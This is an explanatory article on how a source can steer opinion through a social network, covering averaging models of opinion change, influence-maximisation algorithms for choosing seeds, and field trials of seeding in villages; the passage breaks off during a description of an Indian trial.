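# How a strategic source can steer a population's opinion through a social network: from maximising reach to changing beliefs

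## How opinions move between people: the averaging models of 1956 to 1990

Opinion steering in a social network means trying to change what a population thinks by acting on a few of its members and letting the effect spread through their contacts. Advertisers, political parties and states try it, and platforms and groups of AI agents can too. Few of them have the means to persuade everyone directly, so they have to decide which people to act on and what to do to them, and estimate how much everyone else's opinions will change. We call such an actor a source, and the people it acts on directly its seeds.

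A source's influence depends on how opinions pass from person to person. Between 1956 and 1990, social psychologists and mathematicians developed the basic models of this process, in which people shift towards a weighted average of the opinions around them. Much later, computer scientists used these models to choose seeds.

A social network, in the mathematical sense, consists of people and the links between them. Each link has an influence weight, a number that measures how much one person's expressed opinion counts for another. A link can run one way, as when a reader follows a columnist who has never heard of them, or both ways with equal weight, as between friends. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) sorts models on such networks into discrete ones, where a person is in one of a few states such as informed or uninformed, and continuous ones, where an opinion is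 a number. A convenient scale runs from 0, fully against, to 1, fully for.

### Reach, adoption and average opinion

Three people, A, B and C, are connected in a line, so A and C each know only B. Their town proposes to close the high street to cars. A and B are mostly against it, at 0.2, and C is mostly in favour, at 0.8, so the average opinion is 0.4. A campaign for the closure gives A a leaflet, A shows it to B, and B shows it to C. The campaign's reach, meaning the expected number of people who get its message, is now three, the maximum. But if none of them changes their opinion after reading the leaflet, the average is still 0.4.

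The campaign might instead want people to act, for example by signing a petition. C may well sign, having been in favour all along, which gives the campaign a signature without changing anyone's opinion. Or A and B might soften from 0.2 to 0.4 and still not sign. Reach, adoption of a behaviour and average opinion are therefore separate targets, and the best seeds for one need not be the best for another. Studies of real platforms also show that changing people's exposure need not change their opinions as expected. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which researchers cut users' exposure to politically like-minded sources and did not find the predicted fall in polarised attitudes.

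### Repeated averaging

The first averaging model came from the social psychologist John French in 1956. In French's version everyone looks at the opinions on display to them, their own included, and moves to the plain mean; then everyone does it again. The mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved French's conditions for agreement. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot, who wanted a procedure by which a panel of experts could merge their probability estimates, allowed the weights to be unequal. The resulting French-DeGroot rule is

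z_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij z_j(t−1),

where z_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t and w_ij is the weight i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1, and one of them may be a weight on the person's own last opinion.

Repeating this averaging long enough usually produces consensus. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) state that when everyone puts some weight on their own last opinion, the group converges on a single opinion from any starting views if and only if at least one person influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. French was less interested in consensus than in who determines it. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and French measured a person's social power by their weight in that average. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate these powers for a line of three people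 as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the person in the middle has the most influence. In the high street example, the rule brings A, B and C to about 0.371, a little below their starting average of 0.4, because B's opposition has more weight than C's support.

People who average their neighbours' opinions count the same information more than once, which someone updating rationally would not do. B hears C's view, passes some of it to A, and in the next round hears it back from A and treats it as new. *Networks* (2016), a survey by economists, describes this overcounting but reports that naive averaging fits several field experiments on learning better than full rational updating does.

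A worse problem is that real populations do not end up agreeing. The psychologist Robert Abelson built a continuous-time version of the model in the 1960s and found that nearly every variant produced consensus. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that stays divided.

### A fixed inner opinion

One answer, proposed by Michael Taylor in 1968, was to add outside "communication sources", such as mass media, to Abelson's equations. Each source's opinion stayed constant, and people who listened to different sources typically settled on different views. Taylor's model already contains the simplest kind of steering source, which repeats the same message for ever.

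Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, located the constant pull in the person's own circumstances. Whatever formed someone's opinion in the first place, their job or upbringing for instance, goes on acting while they talk to others. The modern form of the model gives each person two opinions. The inner opinion s_i stays fixed. The expressed opinion z_i is what the person shows after hearing from others, and it changes from round to round:

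z_i(t) = a_i s_i + (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij z_j(t−1).

The number a_i, between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. A person with a_i = 1 always expresses their inner opinion. If everyone has a_i = 0, the model reduces to the French-DeGroot rule. Friedkin and Johnsen's original version used one value for the whole group.

Sociologists at the time had separate theories of conformity and of conflict, and Friedkin and Johnsen argued that a single process could account for both. When members of a group start with similar views and influence one another strongly, the stragglers move towards the group. Disagreement lasts when starting views are far apart or influence is weak. *Social positions in influence networks* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1997) gives an example in which influence divides two people who initially agree. Eight people form two cliques with opposed leanings, connected only through one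 member of each. Those two members both start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. With a stubbornness of 0.25 for everyone, they finish at 32.5 and 67.5, because each has moved towards the views of their own clique.

### From inner opinions to the average

Once opinions have settled, last round's values equal this round's, and the update becomes a set of linear equations:

z_i = a_i s_i + (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij z_j.

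Write W for the table of weights, D for the matrix with the stubbornness values on its diagonal, and I for the identity matrix. Then z = Ds + (I − D)Wz, and solving for z gives

z = Qs, with Q = (I − (I − D)W)⁻¹ D.

Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust Opinion Maximization* that opinions settle here if everyone can influence everyone else along some chain of links and at least one person is stubborn to some degree.

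The entry Q_ij is the share of person j's inner opinion in person i's expressed opinion, and each row of Q adds up to 1. Q_ij is also the probability that a random walk through the network starting at person i stops at person j. At each person k, including i, the walk stops with probability a_k. Otherwise it moves to one of k's contacts, chosen at random according to the weights.

A source that cares about the whole population needs the columns. Person i's influence, q_i, is the mean of column i, or how much i's inner opinion counts for people on average, i included. Adding up all the expressed opinions and dividing by the number of people gives

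average opinion = Σ_i q_i s_i.

The q values add up to 1, so each person's q is their share of a fixed total of influence. Raising someone's inner opinion by 0.3 raises the average by 0.3 times that person's q, however complex the network is. Friedkin's *A formal theory of social power* (1986) had already extended French's theory to predict each member's expected influence on the opinions of others. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if everyone is equally stubborn, q is the same quantity as PageRank, the score Google devised to rank web pages, with hyperlinks in place of influence weights.

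Many papers use a version that looks different:

z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij).

Here the weights are raw link strengths that need not add up to 1, and a person's own inner opinion has a weight of 1. If d_i is the sum of i's link weights, this formula is the special case of the general rule in which a_i = 1/(1 + d_i) and each link weight is divided by d_i. It therefore assumes that people with more or stronger links are less stubborn.

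### Three people in a line

Return to A, B and C, with unit weights on both links. A and C have one contact each, so their stubbornness is 1/2, while B has two contacts and a stubbornness of 1/3. The settled opinions satisfy

z_A = (0.2 + z_B)/2, z_B = (0.2 + z_A + z_C)/3, z_C = (0.8 + z_B)/2.

Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives 3z_B = 0.7 + z_B, so z_B = 0.35, z_A = 0.275 and z_C = 0.575. The rounds below start from the inner opinions and compare this result with French's rule.

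| Round | French's rule: A, B, C | With fixed inner opinions: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200, 0.200, 0.800 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.500 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300, 0.367, 0.450 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.372, 0.408 | 0.250, 0.367, 0.550 |
| Settled | 0.371, 0.371, 0.371 | 0.275, 0.350, 0.575 |

The two models give the same result in the first round. After that, people in French's model average their current opinions, while people in Friedkin and Johnsen's model keep returning to their private opinions, which leaves a permanent gap of 0.3 between A and C.

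The matrix Q shows where each settled opinion comes from:

| Expressed opinion of | Share from A's inner opinion | From B's | From C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| C | 1/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 |

Every column has a mean of 1/3, so all three people have the same influence, and the average expressed opinion is 0.4, the same as the average inner opinion. Influence is equal and the two averages match in any unit-weight network whose links run equally both ways, because the link terms cancel when everyone's equations are added together. The University of Ioannina lecture notes *Opinion formation models* point out that adding or removing such links therefore cannot change the average expressed opinion. To change it, a source has to do something else, such as hold one person's expressed opinion at 1.

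A person's influence depends on both their position in the network and their stubbornness. B's central position brings no advantage here only because B is also the least stubborn. If all three had a stubbornness of 1/2, B's influence would rise to 4/9, compared with 5/18 for each of the others, and the average opinion would fall to about 0.367.

### How well averaging describes people

The closest tests come from small discussion groups. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked 80 people in 23 groups to plan the food for a sailing trip from California to Hawaii by splitting calories among carbohydrates, protein and fat. Participants wrote down a preferred split before and after discussing it. The researchers measured the influence weights instead of fitting them to the outcome, and the Friedkin-Johnsen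 predictions correlated with the final positions at 0.978. That figure overstates the model's accuracy because the rules required at least 45% carbohydrates and at most 35% each of protein and fat, which makes much of the pattern easy to predict. The correlation for changes of opinion, 0.829, is more informative and still high.

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats a stronger claim by Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo, that no other model of this kind has been tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin is not a neutral judge, but a different team has found much the same pattern in single encounters. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed 89 students the opinion of one other person at a time, on issues with no correct answer, and recorded 617 such exchanges. On average, the students moved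 towards the other person's opinion, by roughly a third of a point more for each extra point of distance between them.

The Ioannina notes describe a study by Das, Gollapudi and Munagala in which people guessed the number of dots in a picture or the annual sales of a brand, saw other people's supposed answers, and could then revise their own. Some barely moved, some compromised, and some copied an answer they had seen. Copying was the most common response when people saw many answers, and compromise became more common when they saw few. The difference between copying and compromising matters less to a source interested only in the population's average opinion, because someone who copies a contact at random adopts, on average, the mean of their contacts' opinions.

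One omission that could matter more is that the model's weights do not depend on how far apart two people's opinions are, so a committed opponent listens as readily as a friend with nearly the same view. In rival "bounded confidence" models, people ignore opinions too distant from their own. The evidence for this is mixed. Takács and colleagues found no sign of it. Starnini and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's confidence, not the distance between opinions, determined whether they changed their opinions. They also cite an experiment on wealth redistribution in which feeling close to the other person predicted convergence.

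The weights also cannot be negative, so the model rules out people shifting their opinions away from those of someone they distrust. This omission looks fairly safe. Takács and colleagues found no such shift, even when participants had reason to dislike the other person, and a follow-up that Starnini and colleagues describe found only weak evidence of one, when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

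The averaging models also leave out people's reasons for their opinions, which is harder to excuse. Two people who both lean in favour of a proposal, each for a different reason, may exchange reasons and both become more convinced. Averaging cannot produce this result, because an average always lies between the opinions that went into it. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, compared averaging with the exchange of arguments in an experiment, and argument exchange could explain how a group splits into two camps without anyone changing their opinion in reaction against someone else.

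Most of this evidence also comes from small groups in conversation or individual students at a screen. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) notes that the Friedkin-Johnsen model was validated offline, whereas opinions on social media spread through posts, shared news and videos. Researchers usually describe that kind of spread with cascade models, in which a person switches once from inactive to active. The spread happens on a different timescale from that on which people slowly adjust their opinions.

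## Choosing seeds for the widest reach, 2001 to 2014

Cascade models entered computer science through marketing. Hotmail launched its free email service in 1996 and added an advert for it to every message its users sent. The service gained 12 million subscribers in eighteen months on an advertising budget of $50,000, according to Wortman's 2008 survey, *Viral Marketing and the Diffusion of Trends on Social Networks*. Other start-ups spent heavily to win their first customers and went bankrupt when word of mouth did not follow.

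In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson asked how a company could use data to pick those first customers. Companies already used data to decide whom to advertise to, but they judged each person only by what that person was likely to buy. Domingos and Richardson added the customer's network value, the expected profit from everyone the customer leads to buy, directly or through others. Counting this value, a company might profit from giving a free sample to someone whose own purchases would never repay its cost. It might also avoid wasting a sample on someone whose friends would persuade them to buy anyway.

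Domingos and Richardson tried the idea on data from EachMovie, a website that recommended films based on other users' ratings. Their network linked each user to the five others with the most similar tastes, because those people's ratings affected what the site recommended. A few users had a very high network value. In simulated campaigns, advertising to everyone lost money. Choosing customers by their own likely purchases also lost money when the offer was a discount. Campaigns that took network value into account did better. These profits depend on the model, though. They had to assume how strongly an offer raises someone's chance of seeing a film, and their predictions of who would see which film had a correlation of only 0.18 with actual viewing.

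A year later, in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, Richardson and Domingos simplified the model to what is in effect the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, with probabilities of buying in place of opinions and a customer's self-reliance in place of stubbornness. Each customer therefore has a fixed effect on the total, whoever else the company advertises to, and the company can work out everyone's effect at once. On a network of about 75,000 members of the review site Epinions, they found the best advertising plan in 1.05 seconds. They estimated that the fastest search from their earlier paper would have needed about 100 hours without approximations. A plan based on a random 5% of the links still achieved 69% of the extra profit that full knowledge of the network made possible.

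The speed comes from treating influence as additive. Two customers with the same friends each count in full, even if the second only repeats what those friends have heard from the first. If all that matters is whether people have received a message, this counts the shared friends twice, and a source that ignores the overlap will waste seeds.

### Two models of spread

Most later research adopted the version of the problem that Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos set out in 2003 in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. They dropped prices and profits. The source chooses k people to activate at the start, called seeds, and wants the set with the greatest reach. The reach of a seed set A, written σ(A), is the expected number of active people, seeds included, once the spread has stopped. An active person might have heard a rumour, bought a phone or joined a movement.

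Kempe and colleagues analysed two models of how activity spreads. In the independent cascade model, which Goldenberg, Libai and Muller had used in marketing research, only the seeds start out active. When person v becomes active, v gets one chance to activate each inactive contact w, and succeeds with probability p_vw, regardless of what has happened before. If the attempt succeeds, w becomes active in the next round and can then try to activate their own contacts in the same way. The process ends when a round produces no new activations. Someone with three active contacts, each with a 10% chance of success, ends up active with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

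The linear threshold model descends from work by the social scientists Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling in the 1970s. Person v gives each contact w a weight b_vw, and v's weights add up to at most 1. Before the spread begins, each person draws a threshold θ_v at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In each round, an inactive person becomes active if the weights of their active contacts add up to at least their threshold:

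Σ b_vw ≥ θ_v, summing over v's active contacts w.

If someone has three contacts with a weight of 1/3 each and two of them are active, that person becomes active with probability 2/3. In this model the influence of active contacts adds up, whereas in a cascade each one makes a separate attempt to activate the person. In both models, an active person stays active.

Finding the best seeds is NP-hard in both models, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which would give efficient solutions to a very large class of apparently intractable problems. Kempe and colleagues proved this for the cascade model using Set Cover, a classic NP-hard problem that asks whether k groups from a given collection can together include everybody. They represented each group by a person who is certain to activate all its members, so a method that always found the best k seeds would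 also solve Set Cover. A source cannot try every set of seeds either, because there are about 3 × 10⁸⁸ ways to choose 30 seeds from a network of 10,748 people, the size of the one in their experiment.

### Why reach has diminishing returns

A good approximation is possible because reach is submodular. If S is a set of seeds and T is a larger set that contains S, then adding a person v to S raises reach by at least as much as adding v to T:

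σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

This is hard to prove by following a cascade round by round, since every activation changes what can happen next. Whether v's attempt on w succeeds depends on the toss of a biased coin, and it makes no difference if the coin is tossed before the cascade begins rather than when v becomes active. Kempe and colleagues therefore toss the coins for all the links in advance. They call a link live if its coin came up as a success, and blocked otherwise. A person ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to them from one of the seeds.

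Let X be one fixed set of coin tosses, and let R(v, X) be everyone whom v can reach over live links, including v. The number of people whom a set of seeds activates is the size of the union of their R sets. Adding v to the seeds activates the members of R(v, X) who are not already in that union. Since T contains S, the union for T contains the union for S, so v adds at most as many new people to T as to S. The inequality therefore holds for each fixed X.

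Reach is the average of these counts over all possible outcomes of the tosses, each weighted by its probability:

σ(A) = Σ_X Prob(X) · σ_X(A).

If an inequality holds for every outcome, it also holds for the weighted average, which completes the proof.

The threshold model needs a different set of advance tosses, because fixing everyone's threshold in advance does not give diminishing returns. Instead, each person v picks at most one incoming link to be live, choosing the link from w with probability b_vw and no link with the remaining probability. This gives the same spread as the threshold model. Suppose v is still inactive, the contacts who have already failed to activate v have total weight B, and newly active contacts add weight C. Since v's threshold must lie above B, the new contacts activate v with probability C/(1 − B). In the live-link version, v cannot have picked a link from the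 earlier contacts, so the probability that v picked one from the new contacts is also C/(1 − B). The rest of the proof is the same as before.

### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who raises reach the most. Suppose the source can choose two seeds. P and Q are each certain to activate the same three contacts, and R is certain to activate two other people. The table shows how many people each candidate would add, including the candidate.

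| Candidate | Added as first seed | Added after P |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | – |
| Q | 4 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 |

P and Q have the most contacts, but choosing both activates only 5 people, because adding Q to P activates nobody new except Q. The greedy algorithm picks either P or Q, then R, and activates 7 people.

It will not always find the best set, but it can never do very badly. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher had proved a general result on submodular functions in 1978, and Kempe and colleagues applied it to reach. Let OPT be the reach of the best k seeds. At any stage, adding all k of those seeds to the current set would bring reach up to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately must sum to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step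 therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps

σ(A) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) · OPT.

With two seeds the guarantee is 75% of the best possible reach. As the number of seeds grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Calculating reach exactly is intractable in both models, so the source estimates it by simulation. Running enough simulations makes the resulting loss in the guarantee arbitrarily small. In the expanded journal version of their paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) also showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every independent cascade, unless P = NP.

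Kempe and colleagues extended the guarantee to cases where the people a source targets may not become active. In this version, the source divides a budget among several kinds of marketing, each of which raises some people's chances of becoming active. The guarantee holds as long as extra spending has less effect on people the source has already targeted heavily.

### What happens when thresholds are known

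The guarantee depends on the thresholds being random. Suppose D has two contacts, A and B, each with a weight of 1/2, and D's threshold is known to be exactly 1. Seeding A activates only A. Seeding B as well activates both B and D, so the second seed adds more than the first, which violates diminishing returns. If D's threshold is random instead, A alone reaches 1.5 people on average, and B adds another 1.5.

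In a large network, this effect can make it impractical to guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best reach. Kempe and colleagues showed this by adding to the Set Cover network a huge crowd of people who each become active only when every member of the original groups is active. The source activates the whole crowd if its seeds lead to all of those members becoming active, but if even one stays inactive, it reaches only the people in the crowd it seeds directly. An algorithm with such a guarantee would have to tell these two cases apart, and so would solve Set Cover.

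Learning people's thresholds does not harm the source, because it can ignore them and keep its guarantee of 63% of the best expected reach. But the best reach for those particular thresholds may be far greater, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of it.

The guarantee extends well beyond the two original models. Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if thresholds are random and each person's response to their contacts has diminishing returns, then reach across the whole network has diminishing returns too. Mossel and Roch (2006) proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. Their theorem does not apply when a second friend's participation counts for more than the first's, as it may for behaviour that needs reinforcement, such as joining a risky protest.

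### The physicists' network

Kempe and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with three simpler ways of choosing seeds: picking the people with the most links, those with the shortest average distance to everyone else, or people at random. They used a network of 10,748 physicists, in which links joined the roughly 53,000 pairs who had written papers together. They chose up to 30 seeds and simulated the spread 10,000 times for each set.

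Under the linear threshold model, with more weight on frequent co-authors, the greedy seeds activated about 18% more people than the best-connected seeds and over 40% more than the most central ones. Random seeds did far worse. The well-connected and central physicists tended to cluster, so many of them, like P and Q above, activated the same people.

The results changed with the strength of the links. In an independent cascade where each joint paper gave a 1% chance of activating a co-author, a seed activated only about three other people on average, and random seeds did relatively better than under the threshold model. At 10%, one well-chosen seed activated nearly a quarter of the network. Choosing the best-connected or most central people reached about 2,415 people with the first few seeds, but further seeds added hardly any because the first was already likely to activate them. Beyond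 12 seeds, random choice overtook both methods, since it sometimes picked people whom the first cascade would have missed. The greedy algorithm accounted for this overlap from the start and kept adding people, though slowly.

An 18% lead over simply counting links is useful but modest, and it holds only for the influence weights in that simulation. Kempe and colleagues set the strength of each link by a rule and had no measurements of how much the physicists influenced one another. They also could not calculate the best possible reach on a network of this size, so the experiment does not show how close the greedy algorithm came to it. Later field trials would have to test whether chosen seeds do better among real people.

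### Reverse sampling

The original greedy algorithm was slow because, each time it added a seed, it had to estimate how much every remaining person would contribute. Choosing 30 seeds among the physicists, with 10,000 simulations for every candidate set, takes about 3.2 billion simulations. Jure Leskovec and colleagues made an early improvement that used diminishing returns to skip most of these estimates. A candidate's contribution can only shrink as the set of seeds grows, so if it was already too small in the previous round, it doesn't need to be recalculated. This saved a great deal of time in practice but did not improve the worst case.

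In *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) gave an algorithm for the independent cascade model that picks a person at random and finds who would have activated them, rather than working out whom each candidate would activate. The algorithm follows links backwards from the chosen person, crossing each link with its probability of success, and records everyone it reaches. It repeats this for many randomly chosen people.

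A candidate's reach is the sum, over everyone in the network, of the probability that the candidate activates them. Dividing by the number of people n gives the probability that the candidate activates a person picked at random, which is also the probability that the candidate appears in a recorded set. So

reach of u = n × (probability that u appears in a recorded set).

A single collection of sets therefore gives an estimate for every candidate. To choose the seeds, the algorithm takes the person who appears in the most sets, deletes those sets, and repeats. Deleting them prevents a second seed from getting credit for people the first already reaches.

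The earlier example has eight people: P, Q, R, the three contacts P and Q share, and R's two contacts. All the links are certain, so each person always produces the same backward set. P appears in four of the eight sets, those starting from P and the three shared contacts, so its reach is 8 × 4/8 = 4. After the algorithm deletes those four sets, Q appears in one of the remaining sets and R in three, so the algorithm picks R, as before.

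For a network with n people and m links, reverse sampling takes time proportional to (m + n) k log n / ε², where ε is the loss in the guarantee from sampling. Previous algorithms with a comparable guarantee took time proportional to at least mnk. If the numbers of people and links both double, the older algorithms take about four times as long, while reverse sampling takes only slightly more than twice as long. Borgs and colleagues also proved that, for a given number of seeds, no algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee can improve on this dependence on network size by more than a logarithmic factor. One run succeeds with probability at least 3/5, but the algorithm can detect a failure and try again. A source can also stop early and accept a weaker guarantee.

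### What reach leaves out

Fast algorithms made it practical to maximise reach in networks with millions of people, but reach does not measure whether people react well or badly. Someone who shares a campaign video to mock it counts as much as someone who shares it in admiration. The earlier marketing papers paid more attention to people's reactions. Domingos and Richardson wrote that a good customer to target had to be likely to give the product a high rating. Richardson and Domingos warned that someone who habitually gives low ratings can do more harm than good, although their own equation allowed only positive influence.

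Kempe and colleagues let a source value some people more than others. A textbook publisher, for example, could weight each teacher by the size of their class, and a party could give undecided voters more weight than committed ones. The weights cannot be negative, because an extra seed could then lower the total, and the 63% guarantee would no longer apply. Wei Chen and colleagues later studied a version in which people who adopt a product may develop a negative opinion of it and pass that opinion on.

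Reach also doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moves, or whose opinion has the most influence on the average. A person who goes from 0.45 to 0.55 counts the same as one who goes from 0.1 to 0.9, if both become active. In the high street example, a leaflet that everyone is certain to pass on reaches all three residents whoever gets it first, even when B has more influence on the average opinion than A or C. In 2013, researchers began to choose seeds for their effect on the average opinion.

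The remaining omission, that active people never change back, is easier to fix. Kempe and colleagues described a version of the threshold model in which everyone draws a new threshold in every round, so an active person can lapse. The source then tries to maximise the total time people spend active, and it may do better by activating some seeds later instead of all at the start. Making a separate copy of each person for each round turns this into the original problem on a larger network, and the 63% guarantee still holds. But people in this version lapse because of a random draw. Unlike people in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they have no inner opinion to return to, so the source cannot use this version to predict who would go back to their old view.

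## Tests of seeding on real people, 2007 to 2026

In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued that the mass media influence most people indirectly, through a minority of "opinion leaders" who pass on what they read and hear. Long before computer scientists wrote algorithms for picking seeds, this theory gave marketers the rule that a source should find and persuade opinion leaders first. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) objected that the theory never explained how influence over one's own acquaintances becomes influence over a whole society.

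Watts and Dodds simulated this missing step in a network of 10,000 people linked at random. In their version of the threshold model, each person adopts a new idea once a certain share of their contacts have adopted it. That share averages 18%, and every run starts with a single adopter. They defined influentials as the 10% of people who influence the most others, and compared the cascades started by influentials with those started by average people.

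Whether a large cascade happened depended mainly on how densely people were linked. With too few links, an idea soon ran out of people to spread to, and with too many, one adopter was too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them. In between, almost anyone could set off a large cascade. When people influenced three others on average, an influential person influenced about six, yet the cascades they started were barely larger than anyone else's. A cascade needed a large connected group of people who would adopt after seeing one contact do so. If people adopted once 18% of their contacts had, only those with five contacts or fewer could be persuaded by a single contact, so the best-connected people were usually too hard to persuade to help an idea spread early on. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind and dry fuel and hardly at all on the spark.

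Their conclusion held under most of the changes they made to the model. When they sorted people into groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average, because they mostly influenced one another. Influentials mattered more when a few people could directly influence over 100 others. In networks barely dense enough for large cascades, they then started cascades more than ten times the average size. Watts and Dodds knew of no study that had found personal influence on that scale. But they left out journalists, celebrities and bloggers, whose influence comes through media and who include many of the people an online campaign would most want to recruit.

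Studies of real adoption have found mixed evidence on whether well-connected people have more influence. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, cite research on new pharmaceutical products in which well-connected people did, and research on media preferences in which opinion leaders had no more influence than others once the analysis allowed for people choosing similar friends. They argue that the value of seeding well-connected people depends on the rest of the network. They simulated 100 people with an average of seven contacts and a threshold of 15%, and seeded the ten with the most contacts. Everyone adopted when the links were random, but only slightly more than half did when the links were concentrated on a few hubs. People outside the hubs then had few links to one another, so they couldn't reinforce adoption that began at the hubs.

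Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential*, found that even a little advertising removes a hub's advantage as a seed. Adverts create new starting points all over the network, so it matters less where the first one was.

### One exposure or several

Someone can learn news from one friend, but may want to see several friends join a strike before joining. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called the first kind of spread simple contagion and the second complex contagion, and the best seeds for one can be useless for the other.

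Suppose twelve people sit in a circle, and each is in contact with the two nearest people on each side. A source can choose two seeds. If one exposure is enough, the source should put them on opposite sides of the circle, where they reach everyone in two rounds. Seeds sitting side by side take three rounds because they share contacts. But if people adopt only after two of their contacts have, seeds on opposite sides persuade nobody, since no one is in contact with both. Seeds side by side persuade the people next to them, who then help persuade the next people along, and everyone has adopted after five rounds.

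When people adopt only after several of their contacts have, the second seed can add far more people than the first, so the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee does not apply. Random seeding also does worse, because it tends to scatter seeds. In simulations of this kind in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), random seeds achieved about half of the best possible spread, while a method that used information about which groups tend to act together achieved about 80%. When people needed a very large share of their contacts to adopt first, even the best seeds produced little spread.

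### Vitamins, chlorine and planting pits

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared three ways of choosing seeds in 32 villages in rural Honduras, with 5,773 participants. They introduced two health products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to each method, and in every village they seeded 5% of the participants. The first method picked seeds at random, and the second picked the people named most often by other villagers as a friend or relative. The third picked random villagers and seeded one friend of each. This method relies on the friendship paradox, which is that a random person's friend tends to have more friends than that person does, because people with many friends appear on many lists of friends.

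Each seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to people outside their household. Recipients could exchange a ticket for the same product at a local shop for a small fee. Anyone who used one of these tickets got four more to pass on. The main outcome was the share of available tickets that villagers redeemed, which is a measure of behaviour.

| Seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
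|---|---|---|
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

The most-named villagers had 2.2 times as many nominations as random ones, yet they did worse as seeds for the vitamins. Kim and colleagues suggest that they clustered together and kept reaching the same people, like the physicists in the earlier simulations. Every seed also had just four tickets to give out, which limited the advantage of having more friends.

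The vitamin result is less secure than it looks, because the comparison of redemption rates treats each ticket as a separate observation. The researchers assigned whole villages, with only nine per method. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, people still redeemed tickets from nominated friends faster than tickets from random seeds, but there was no clear difference for tickets one step further from the seeds. The advantage may therefore have come mostly from whom the seeds knew, with little further spread.

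The choice of seeds made no difference to how many people took up chlorine. Villagers already wanted vitamins, which were easy to take but hard to get. They knew chlorine as something for washing clothes, and using it on drinking water took several steps and a change of habit. Kim and colleagues suggest that villagers needed reinforcement from several people before taking up chlorine, and Hsiao and Christakis later found some support for this in the same data. Among villages where the most-named people were the seeds, chlorine uptake was lower in those whose links were more concentrated on a few individuals. Vitamin uptake showed no such pattern. But there were only nine of these villages per product, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

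Kim and colleagues also tested what people knew about the products. In the vitamin villages, 30.8% of ticket recipients scored highly where the seeds were nominated friends, compared with 27.6% under each of the other two methods. The raw difference could easily be due to chance, but it was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics of the people and villages. They did not observe whether anyone used the products at home.

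Lori Beaman, Ariel BenYishay, Jeremy Magruder and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested the two kinds of contagion more directly in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021). They mapped social networks in 200 villages in Malawi and trained two farmers in each to plant crops in pits that hold water. They chose the pair who would do best under simple contagion in some villages, and under complex contagion in others. In the rest, they used where farmers lived as a stand-in for the network, or let a government agricultural adviser choose. The main outcome was again a behaviour, whether other farmers took up the technique. Adoption fitted complex contagion, with most farmers needing to learn from more than one person before trying the technique. Choosing seeds by network theory could outperform the advisers' choices.

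### Asking who spreads the news

Mapping a village's network is expensive, so Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, instead asked residents who would be good at spreading news. In their first trial, in 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told three or five households in each village that anyone who made a free call to a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. These seeds were "gossips" nominated by residents, respected village elders or random households. Calling was a behaviour, but it was so easy and rewarding that the number of calls mostly showed how many people had heard about the offer.

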